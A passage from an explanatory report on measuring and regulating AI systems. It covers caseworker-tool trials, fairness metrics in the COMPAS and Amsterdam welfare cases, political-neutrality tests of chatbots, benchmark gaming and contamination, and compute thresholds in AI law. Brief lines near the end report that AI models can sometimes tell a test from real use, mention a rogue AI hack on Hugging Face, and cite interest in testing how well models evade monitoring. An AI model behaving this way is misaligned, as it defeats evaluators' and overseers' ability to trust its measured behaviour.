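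Eight officials worked on 200 past claims, using the tool in alternate weeks. Four officials handled each claim, two with the tool and two without. Reviewers from the department then compared the resulting questionnaires in pairs, without knowing how each one was produced.

The tool did well on the usual tests. All eight officials found it useful. In 54% of comparisons, reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questionnaires the department had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the originals. But the officials were on average only four seconds faster with the tool, a difference that chance could easily explain. They asked slightly more questions with it, 4.3 instead of 3.8, and reviewers had no clear preference between work done with and without the tool.

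The comparison with past questionnaires was misleading because the officials' work was also better than the originals when they didn't use AI. Reviewers preferred this unaided work in 56% of comparisons and the original in 26%. The officials may have been unusually skilled, or taken more care because researchers were watching, and they had no backlog to clear. An agency that compared the tool only with its old records might have credited the software with an improvement that came from better working conditions.

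The trial leaves important questions open. The department did not choose the eight officials at random, and nobody's benefits depended on the result. The reviewers judged only the questions, so the trial could not show whether claimants would have received more accurate decisions. A larger model might have done better. Two officials who said the tool often gave them new ideas produced better questionnaires with it, but two people are too few to show that it helps weaker staff in general.

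A second study, Chen, Esposito and colleagues' *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, did include a live pilot. It tested a chatbot that explains benefit rules to the staff who help people apply. Nava, the company that built the chatbot, took part in the evaluation. In a randomised trial with 125 caseworkers, seeing the chatbot's answers raised their accuracy by an estimated 40% on average, but the clients' questions were hypothetical. During the 14-week pilot in Los Angeles County, about 65% of caseworkers with access used the chatbot, asking an average of 14 questions each, or roughly one a week. Use declined over time, and even a tool that gives very good answers can change little if staff rarely use it. The evidence on whether the chatbot made caseworkers' jobs easier was inconclusive.

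Both studies took many hours of staff time, and Colorado's officials had a backlog of real claims. An agency could not repeat such a trial after every software update. It could run a benchmark after each update and save the trials for new systems or major changes.

### Attempts at common practice in 2026

Several bodies tried in 2026 to make AI tests more consistent. In January NIST published a draft, AI 800-2, with a glossary and voluntary advice on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Testers who followed it would share some definitions and much of their procedure, but each would still choose its own benchmark. AI 800-3 adds the two definitions of accuracy and methods for calculating the margin of error. NIST demonstrated these on 22 leading models.

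There has been less help for monitoring deployed systems. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-4, draws on workshops with practitioners and a review of research. It organises monitoring into categories, which RadarFirst's *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve* lists as functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. These categories give people a common vocabulary, but the practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on how to monitor a system, which the report's list of difficulties does not provide. Monitoring after deployment is the area that matters most for hiring and benefits software, because the software's effects depend so much on staff and procedures.

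Governments have also worked together through an international network of AI institutes, whose ten members include the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya. The network completed its first guidance in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance, NAAIMES (2026), covers procedure but not how to design a test or interpret the results. It also leaves out most tests of AI agents and attempts to make a model misbehave. Testers in Japan and Kenya could therefore run a test in the same way and still disagree about what the score meant.

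NIST also began its own testing programme in July. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that it uses exclusive data, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* explains that models will not have seen the questions in advance. The programme gives every participant the same procedure and tester, as NIST's face-recognition tests did. The first round covers models that interpret images as well as text, not systems that make decisions about people.

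| Attempt | What it helps people share |
|---|---|
| AI 800-2 (draft) | Procedure, some definitions and advice on reporting |
| AI 800-3 | Definitions of accuracy and a procedure for margins of error |
| AI 800-4 | Categories for describing monitoring |
| The international network's guidance | Procedure |
| NIST's testing programme | Procedure, with a single tester |
| Bean and colleagues' checklist | Form of reporting |

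None of these sets a pass mark, so a legislature or regulator would have to choose one for each use.

The public cannot see some testing procedures. On 3 August, the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not disclose the document or the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

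A shared form of reporting may be the easiest improvement. AI companies already publish a "system card" with many new models, but they decide for themselves how much to say about each test. Bean and colleagues suggest that benchmark creators attach a completed checklist and explain any item they skip. Companies could do something similar for every score, listing the tasks they used and left out, the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the marking method. If a company reported "358 of 477, with 23 problems not run" instead of only "75%", readers could work out that the score on all 500 problems would have been between 71.6% and 76.2%.

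## Can people who disagree about fairness share a metric?

People who disagree about fairness can share the counts behind a metric, but often not the metric itself. Two people may accept the same data, calculate correctly and still disagree about whether a system is biased, because each cares about a different kind of error. Better measurement cannot settle this disagreement. If the outcome a system predicts is more common in one group than another, no realistic system can satisfy every common definition of fairness at once.

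### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, developed by the US company Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for the risk that they will reoffend. Courts can use such scores when they decide on bail, sentences or parole. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. It had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants among people who did not reoffend, and had rated black defendants low-risk about half as often as white defendants among people who did.

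Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for everyone, because about the same share of black and white defendants with that rating went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reexamined the records of 6,150 defendants and found that both ProPublica's claim of unequal errors and Northpointe's reply were accurate. The errors remained unequal even at a "high risk" cutoff of 7, which some critics had said ProPublica should have used instead of 4.

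The two sides used different denominators. Northpointe started with the people rated high-risk and asked how many reoffended, which is what a judge reading the score needs to know. ProPublica started with the people who did not reoffend and asked how many had been rated high-risk, which would matter more to a defendant who intends to stay out of trouble.

### Why no score can satisfy both

Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups. The base rate, the share who would reoffend, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. In each group, the tool flags 80% of those who would reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags would reoffend.

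| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 100 (20%) | 40 (5%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |

By Northpointe's test, the tool is fair. By ProPublica's, it is four times as harsh on people in group A who would not reoffend. The gap follows from a formula that Chouldechova gives, here in slightly different notation:

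false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Here p is the base rate, v is the share of flags that are correct, and c is the share of reoffenders the tool flags. Group A's false alarm rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, and group B's is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. If two groups have the same v and c but different base rates, their false alarm rates must differ, unless the tool never flags the wrong person or never catches any reoffenders.

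The designers could equalise the false alarm rates, but only by giving up something else. If they cut group A's rate to 5% and kept 80% of its flags correct, the tool would catch 100 of that group's 500 reoffenders instead of 400. If they raised group B's rate to 20% and still caught 80% of its reoffenders, only half of that group's flags would be correct.

A more accurate tool would shrink the gap. If it caught 95% of reoffenders and 95% of its flags were right, the false alarm rates would be 5% and 1.25%. The gap would be less than four percentage points instead of 15, but group A's rate would still be four times as high. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. By the same formula, any score that passed Northpointe's test and caught the same share of reoffenders in each group would have produced about 1.6 times as many false alarms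 per black non-reoffender as per white one. Most of the disparity that ProPublica reported would therefore have appeared in any such score.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions:

1. Of the people who receive a score of, say, 30%, about 30% should reoffend, in each group separately.
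2. People who will not reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.
3. People who will reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Nearly meeting them requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risk without a computer.

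Better data could resolve part of the COMPAS dispute. "Reoffending" in such studies usually means a new arrest, and if police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the true base rates are closer together than 51% and 39%. But unless the difference in base rates disappeared, someone would still have to decide which errors matter more.

The answer may depend on what happens to people with high scores. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, people who would not have reoffended serve an extra 2.4 months on average in group A and 0.6 in group B. If the rating instead brings help finding work, a false alarm mostly costs taxpayers money, and people may worry more about those the tool misses. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

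### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam faced this choice when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications staff should investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home, and more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and to find real problems in a higher share of them. It gave its code and test results to journalists, including those at Lighthouse Reports, whose *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the model's results on several definitions of fairness.

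| Share of people in each group | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

These figures describe the first version of the model, which treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. New York's impact ratio is closest to the first measure because it compares how often a tool selects people from each group, whether or not those selections are correct.

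The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly and thought the last one was too concerned with the model's efficiency. The choice has a weakness. If a tool wrongly flagged 100 of the 1,000 people in each of the two invented groups, the burden would be equal by Amsterdam's measure, but the tool would have flagged 20% of the people who had done nothing wrong in group A and 12.5% of those in group B.

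To reduce the bias, the city's data scientists changed the weights of past cases in the model's training data. The share of applicants wrongly flagged became almost the same for Western and non-Western nationals. However, the gap between these groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tested for.

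Amsterdam had tested its own caseworkers for bias, which governments rarely do before they introduce a model like Smart Check. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, whereas the first version of Smart Check was harsher on men and foreigners. Before the pilot, the city said in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. The claim was still there in September 2025, two years after the pilot ended.

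The 2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. A higher threshold would have reduced investigations, but Lighthouse Reports found the new bias harder to explain.

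The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, a 15-member body that represents welfare recipients and includes some of them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the council first saw the plan in 2021 and persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. It wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that checking everyone by algorithm was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Improving the model's error rates would not have fully answered this objection, because treating Dutch and foreign applicants equally does not make it proportionate to score them all.

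The project manager, Paul de Koning, thought there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to agree. The elected city council had even less influence. Its members learned of the project in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. One member, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking for their vote.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. De Koning's team wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but could not say for certain that it wasn't discriminating. The city had spent roughly €500,000. It went back to using the caseworkers whose decisions its own test had found to be biased. A promised report on human bias has been postponed several times.

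Measurement helped here, because without the pilot's figures the city might have kept a model that had looked fair in earlier tests. But Groot Wassink could not tell from those figures whether the model was more biased than the caseworkers, because the model had fully replaced their screening during the pilot, leaving the city nothing to compare it with.

### Neutral chatbots

Political neutrality is harder to measure than wrongful investigations, because many political questions have no correct answer to compare a chatbot's reply with. Even so, in July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its only example of the "ideological dogmas" that models must not favour. Someone on the left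 could reasonably object that this definition of neutrality is itself partisan.

The order directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, to avoid prescribing too much. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) therefore sets no metric and no pass mark. Agencies must ask suppliers for an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for the results of the supplier's own bias tests. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting suppliers evaluate themselves. An agency can end a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation, but the supplier has no agreed measure to show that it complied.

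Developers and researchers have tried at least five approaches, each with its own idea of what neutral means:

| Approach | A neutral model | How it could pass and still seem biased |
|---|---|---|
| Political questionnaire | Scores near the centre of a political scale | The centre of the scale may itself be partisan |
| Matched prompts | Gives equal help and uses a similar tone on opposing subjects | The subjects may not be equivalent |
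| Content of answers | Gives arguments from both sides | One side's arguments may be weaker |
| Approval | Pleases both sides equally, and as much as possible | Both sides may like a false answer |
| Editorial rules | Follows rules that experts wrote | Other experts might write different rules |

Questionnaires usually place leading models on the left, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) warns that a single run is unreliable. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), Törnberg and Schimmel gave three questionnaires to six models and varied only what the person asking said about themselves. From 30,990 responses, they concluded that such tests partly measure how a model adapts to whoever appears to be asking. A test that always uses the same anonymous prompt would miss this. For CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026),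 researchers therefore had 160 people ask the same questions in their own ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections, with and without the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations.

OMB mentions matched prompts as an example of a test suppliers might run. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses pairs such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism, and asks the model to argue for and against each. It scores tone and helpfulness separately because a model could write both essays but write one grudgingly. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) takes the expert approach. It holds that neutrality "does not admit a single scalar definition" and uses different rules for different types of question.

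In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticise OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic for keeping important details of their neutrality tests private, considering only the American left and right, and not asking people to judge the answers. They base their own definition of neutrality on how many people on each side approve of an answer. Suppose that 70% of supporters and 70% of opponents of gun control approve of an answer that gives both sides' arguments. An answer in favour of gun control gets approval from 85% of supporters and 55% of opponents, and a refusal to answer gets 40% from each. The first answer is the most neutral of the three because both sides approve of it equally and prefer it to the refusal, which is also balanced.

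In one study, 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 divisive issues. Answers with a short paragraph from each side did best most often, and the two sides' approval of them differed by less than five percentage points on average. People's approval of these answers was, on average, less than ten points below their approval of answers that simply agreed with them. This suggests that people who disagree about abortion or immigration can still agree on what a good answer looks like.

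The different measures agree about some models but not others. Stray and colleagues found that the usual answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama pleased liberals more than conservatives, while Grok's showed no such lean overall. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, tested models for The Washington Post by checking which side's arguments they gave. The model behind ChatGPT gave almost exclusively left-leaning arguments, which is consistent with Stray and colleagues' finding. But Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers, and Grok gave left-leaning arguments more often on average. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that some evaluations put Grok on the left, while another found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight.

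These results may differ because the tests used different versions of the models or different questions. They could also all be correct. Gemini might give both sides' arguments but make the liberal ones more convincing, in which case it would pass the newspaper's test and fail the test of equal approval. An agency that wanted to buy a neutral model could choose Gemini or reject it, depending on which measure it used.

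Equal approval also works only for questions of value. Stray and colleagues deliberately asked about matters such as carbon taxes, not whether the climate is changing. When people disagree about a fact, the true answer may please one side far more than the other. The US government faced this problem after it launched a chatbot on America.gov in September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), the chatbot at first contradicted Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, but soon stopped answering some political questions, including ones about past elections. Refusing to answer might look more neutral, but it does less to meet the order's other requirement, that answers be truthful.

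### Whether people care most about the largest gaps

A pass mark such as 0.8 implies that larger disparities deserve attention first. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that the public often disagrees. The researchers gave AI agents invented identities that differed in race, gender or political views, and had them make everyday choices. In one case, only 25% of the "very conservative" agents completed the census online, while all the others did, a gap of 75 percentage points.

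The researchers then showed 500 Americans pairs of such cases and asked which more urgently needed a review for bias. Across 8,010 choices, the size of the gap hardly predicted people's priorities for race (a correlation of 0.04) or gender (0.06). It predicted them better for political views (0.26), but still accounted for only about 7% of the variation. People gave more priority to high-stakes decisions and to cases in which every agent in a group made the same choice.

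The study probably understates how much the size of a gap matters, because participants knew that every case had a statistically significant gap. They might have cared more about size if some gaps had been trivial. They also judged simulated choices, not decisions about real people. Still, a regulator who ranked cases only by the size of the gap would often start with ones these participants thought less urgent.

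That does not mean the regulator should adopt the crowd's judgments instead. When two participants saw the same pair, they chose the same case only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Some also dismissed a disparity because it matched a stereotype they believed, or objected to one because it didn't. When male agents called a child's caregiver more often than female agents did, one participant thought the numbers must be wrong because women are "more attentive to children's needs for sure".

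### Agreeing on what to publish

All sides could agree on several quantities that every organisation must publish, and leave the pass mark to politics. For a system that flags people, these could be four counts for each group: how many people it rightly flagged, wrongly flagged, rightly cleared and wrongly cleared. Those counts would be enough to calculate every measure in the COMPAS and Amsterdam disputes. Northpointe and ProPublica could each have calculated their preferred measure from the same table.

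Amsterdam came close to doing this. Data-protection law prevented it from handing over individual records, so the city ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and released the four counts for eight characteristics, including gender, citizenship and parenthood. The journalists used these counts to find the bias against parents. The arrangement took a lot of time, and the journalists had to trust the city's figures, some of which the city could not exactly reproduce. But they did not have to agree with the city about fairness. Rotterdam told them that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, so nobody could have compared the two cities on any definition of fairness.

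With the counts in public, politicians can argue about the real choice. In the example of groups A and B, a council could debate whether to spare 75 people in group A a false alarm at the cost of missing 300 more reoffenders. One party might vote for that and another against, and both could use the same figures. If power changed hands, the new majority could move the pass mark and still compare the results with earlier years. (Whether a legislature, a regulator or some other body should set it is a separate question.)

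Chatbot suppliers could similarly publish how often a model refuses to answer, how often it gives both sides' arguments, how much each side approves of its answers and how accurate it is on factual questions. If the government's chatbot began avoiding questions about elections, the refusal rate would rise, and members of Congress could ask why without first agreeing on what neutrality means.

Publishing more figures also makes it easier to pick a convenient one. Amsterdam could have said that its flags were wrong less often for foreigners, while its critics said that innocent foreigners were far more likely to be flagged. A court or an auditor can examine both claims, but many voters won't. English voters reacted to their council's star rating but showed no sign of reacting to its more detailed score.

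### The choice of quantities is political too

A more basic objection is that someone has to choose what to measure, and that choice can settle a disagreement before anyone debates it. In The Regulatory Review, Jacobs and Mulligan make this point about any concept an agency turns into a number. They want the public to participate when officials define the concept and decide how to measure it, as well as later, when officials convert a vague word such as "appropriate" into a fixed value. If the political process set only the pass mark, experts would still make the earlier decisions.

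Choosing which groups to compare shows the difficulty of sharing a metric. Amsterdam's own tests left out parents, so without outside journalists the published figures would have contained no sign of a problem. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. No organisation can report on every combination, so somebody must decide whose treatment to count. Five yes-or-no characteristics make 32 groups, and the 1,600 applications in Amsterdam's pilot would have left an average of 50 in each, enough to detect only the largest gaps.

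All four counts also depend on how officials define a correct decision. Amsterdam trained and tested its model on whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that the city admitted was open to interpretation. If caseworkers were too suspicious of one group, the table would count some innocent people in that group as correctly flagged. This error would affect every measure calculated from the table.

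The figures are also hard to translate into law. The Netherlands is developing a national technical agreement on tests to help prevent discrimination by profiling algorithms. But *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026), a Dutch research report, finds that lawyers and data scientists are often still unsure how far such tests overlap with the legal test for discrimination. A judge might therefore need different measures from the ones the agreement recommended.

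The objection is right that no list of quantities is neutral, but a list is easier to correct than a single metric. Parents in Amsterdam could ask for another row in the table without anyone giving up a figure they already rely on. A dispute over a single official definition of fairness is harder to settle, because one side's measure has to replace the other's. The agreement would work better if the people a system judges helped choose the groups and the definition of an error, and could propose additions later.

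A shared metric would not have satisfied the Participation Council, whose members wanted a say in whether Amsterdam should score welfare applicants at all. The city would have had to settle that question before it chose what to measure.

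## What happens to a measure once law and markets depend on it?

A measure often becomes less valid once money or legal duties depend on it. Suppose Amsterdam and Rotterdam agreed to publish the same counts for their welfare models, and bad counts could get a model shut down. Officials in both cities would then have a reason to improve the counts, and they might be able to do so without treating claimants better.

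### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, described the problem in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975). British officials had relied on a fairly stable relationship between interest rates, incomes and the amount of money people held, but it broke down after they began using it to control the money supply. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", which became known as Goodhart's law. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it the better-known form, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her version is stronger, since Goodhart described only a tendency.

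A benefits agency that loses few appeals may usually be deciding claims well. But if a minister starts to reward agencies for losing few appeals, an agency can either decide claims better or make it harder to appeal. Once enough agencies make it harder to appeal, a low number of lost appeals no longer indicates good decisions.

A measure can lose its value in at least three ways:

- **Gaming:** people improve the result without improving what it stands for.
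- **Neglect:** people work on what the measure covers and let other things get worse.
- **Drift:** the world changes, so the measure no longer tracks what it used to track.

Drift can happen even if nobody responds to the measure, so it is not strictly an example of Goodhart's law. But an overseer who relies on the measure faces the same problem.

### Gaming an emissions test

To sell a diesel car in the US, Volkswagen had to show in a laboratory that the car emitted no more than a set amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The test followed a fixed routine. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised it from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that about 482,000 cars had this software and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount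 on the road.

The regulators had a shared definition, a shared test procedure and a pass mark, and the cars passed. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the difference between test and road emissions by driving a few cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

An employer could game a pass mark for hiring tools more easily. The tool in the New York example had an impact ratio of 0.67 for women. If the law required 0.8, the employer could reach it by sending eight more women through to interview and then rejecting all eight.

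### What surgeons' report cards left out

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, by hospital and by surgeon. The rates covered only patients who had the operation, so they excluded anyone a surgeon turned away.

Suppose a surgeon sees 100 fairly healthy patients, 2% of whom would die after surgery, and 20 very ill ones. Of the very ill, 20% would die with surgery and 40% without it.

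| | Operates on everyone | Turns away the very ill |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 120 | 100 |
| Deaths after surgery | 6 | 2 |
| Published death rate | 5% | 2% |
| Deaths among patients turned away | 0 | 8 |
| All deaths | 6 | 10 |

If the surgeon turned away the very ill, the published rate would fall by more than half, but four more people would die. Both states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, which should have reduced this incentive. But a surgeon who examines a patient can notice dangers that the formula leaves out.

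Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those elsewhere, before and after the report cards were published. In the two states, the patients selected for bypass surgery became less ill by roughly 4 to 5%, judging by what hospitals had spent on them in the previous year. Surgeons performed more operations, but the extra ones went to healthier patients. The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but on balance costs rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done harm, at least in the short run.

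By contrast, *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues, 1994) reported that the state's official adjusted death rate had fallen by 41% between 1989 and 1992. Some of that improvement was probably real. Dranove and colleagues followed heart-attack patients whether or not they had surgery, so they could look for harm that the official rate would miss.

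New York City's audits of hiring tools create a similar risk. They leave out age, so a supplier could adjust its tool to improve the published ratios without noticing that older applicants were doing worse.

### Benchmarks that companies compete on

Benchmark scores help AI companies win customers and investors. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, one of them came second on LMArena, a website where volunteers compare anonymous answers from two models. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has since said that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Each score may have been accurate for the model that earned it, but a customer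 could not get all those scores from one product.

The doubts about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, concern who had access to the problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Branford and Kraft write that OpenAI had paid for creating the benchmark and had agreed with its maker, Epoch AI, to keep this secret until the announcement. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train the model on the problems. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it the following April.

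That gap does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The public model differed from the announced one, and OpenAI may have given the announced model more computing time or tested it on a different selection of problems. Branford and Kraft go too far when they argue that the arrangement "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". But readers of the 25% score did not know they had a reason to ask for an independent test.

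A benchmark can lose its value without any such arrangement. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by the test.

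OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some automatic checks rejected correct solutions, for example for not using a function name that the task never mentioned. Others tested for features that were not part of the task. If a model could pass those 82 only by luck or memory, by skill it could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that.

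Some of the answers were also in the models' training data, because the problems came from public code that developers use for training. OpenAI tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that all three could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the task and the solution from a problem's identification number alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. OpenAI did not estimate how many points this prior exposure added to any model's score, so nobody can correct the scores by simply subtracting those points.

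Other benchmarks become less useful because models improve. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores. AI models can also sometimes distinguish a test from real use.

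### Counting computing power

Several laws on powerful AI models determine which models they cover by the number of arithmetical operations, such as multiplications, used in training. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless its provider shows otherwise, and the provider takes on extra duties. California's threshold is ten times as high, at 10²⁶, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). New York's original law also used 10²⁶ (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*). Amendments that take effect in January 2027 align it with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

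Engineers often estimate the number of operations needed to train a model by multiplying the number of its adjustable values by the number of words and parts of words in its training text, then by six. A model with 500 billion values, trained on 20 trillion words and parts of words, takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

Legislators chose training compute as a measure because they could not measure danger directly. In *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, they call it "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" as of the time the law took effect. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that computing power is objective and quantifiable and lets regulators step in early. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, but no one can test what a model can do until the model exists.

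Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, which weakens a limit based on operations. Suppose better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations this year could be matched next year with 3.3 × 10²⁵, the year after with 1.1 × 10²⁵, and in the third year with 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU's threshold. Models just under the original limit would have become much more capable, even though the limit hadn't changed.

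This has probably already happened to California's limit. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

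McCandlish also blamed the 10²⁶ limit for the law's failure to cover the attack on Hugging Face that involved an OpenAI model. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

Kaplan's statement is weaker evidence against the EU's limit. A model can use fewer than 10²⁶ operations but more than 10²⁵, and Anthropic did not publish a figure for each model. Anthropic may also be unusually efficient, as McCandlish believes. Outsiders cannot check this because most developers keep these numbers secret. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent technical way to verify them.

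The secrecy makes it hard to debate where the limit should be. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers, which would bring more of its own models under regulation. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, objected on 30 November that a 10²⁵ limit could burden smaller companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put leading models at around 10²⁷. Four days later, Kaplan revealed that some leading models had used less than a tenth of that. A revenue test could partly address Sacks's objection. California already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

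Training is also only part of the computing a model uses. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train into one model might take only 10²⁴ training operations in another that makes many attempts at each question and reasons for longer. The EU's limit and the US government's since-revoked reporting limit both leave out computing done after training.

Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, might have the same problem. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories use it to set common limits. But a developer can improve a model greatly in the next stage, reinforcement learning, without changing its pretraining loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same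 loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has safety risks of its own. He wants to combine tests of what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new systems.

### Oversight that examines its own instruments

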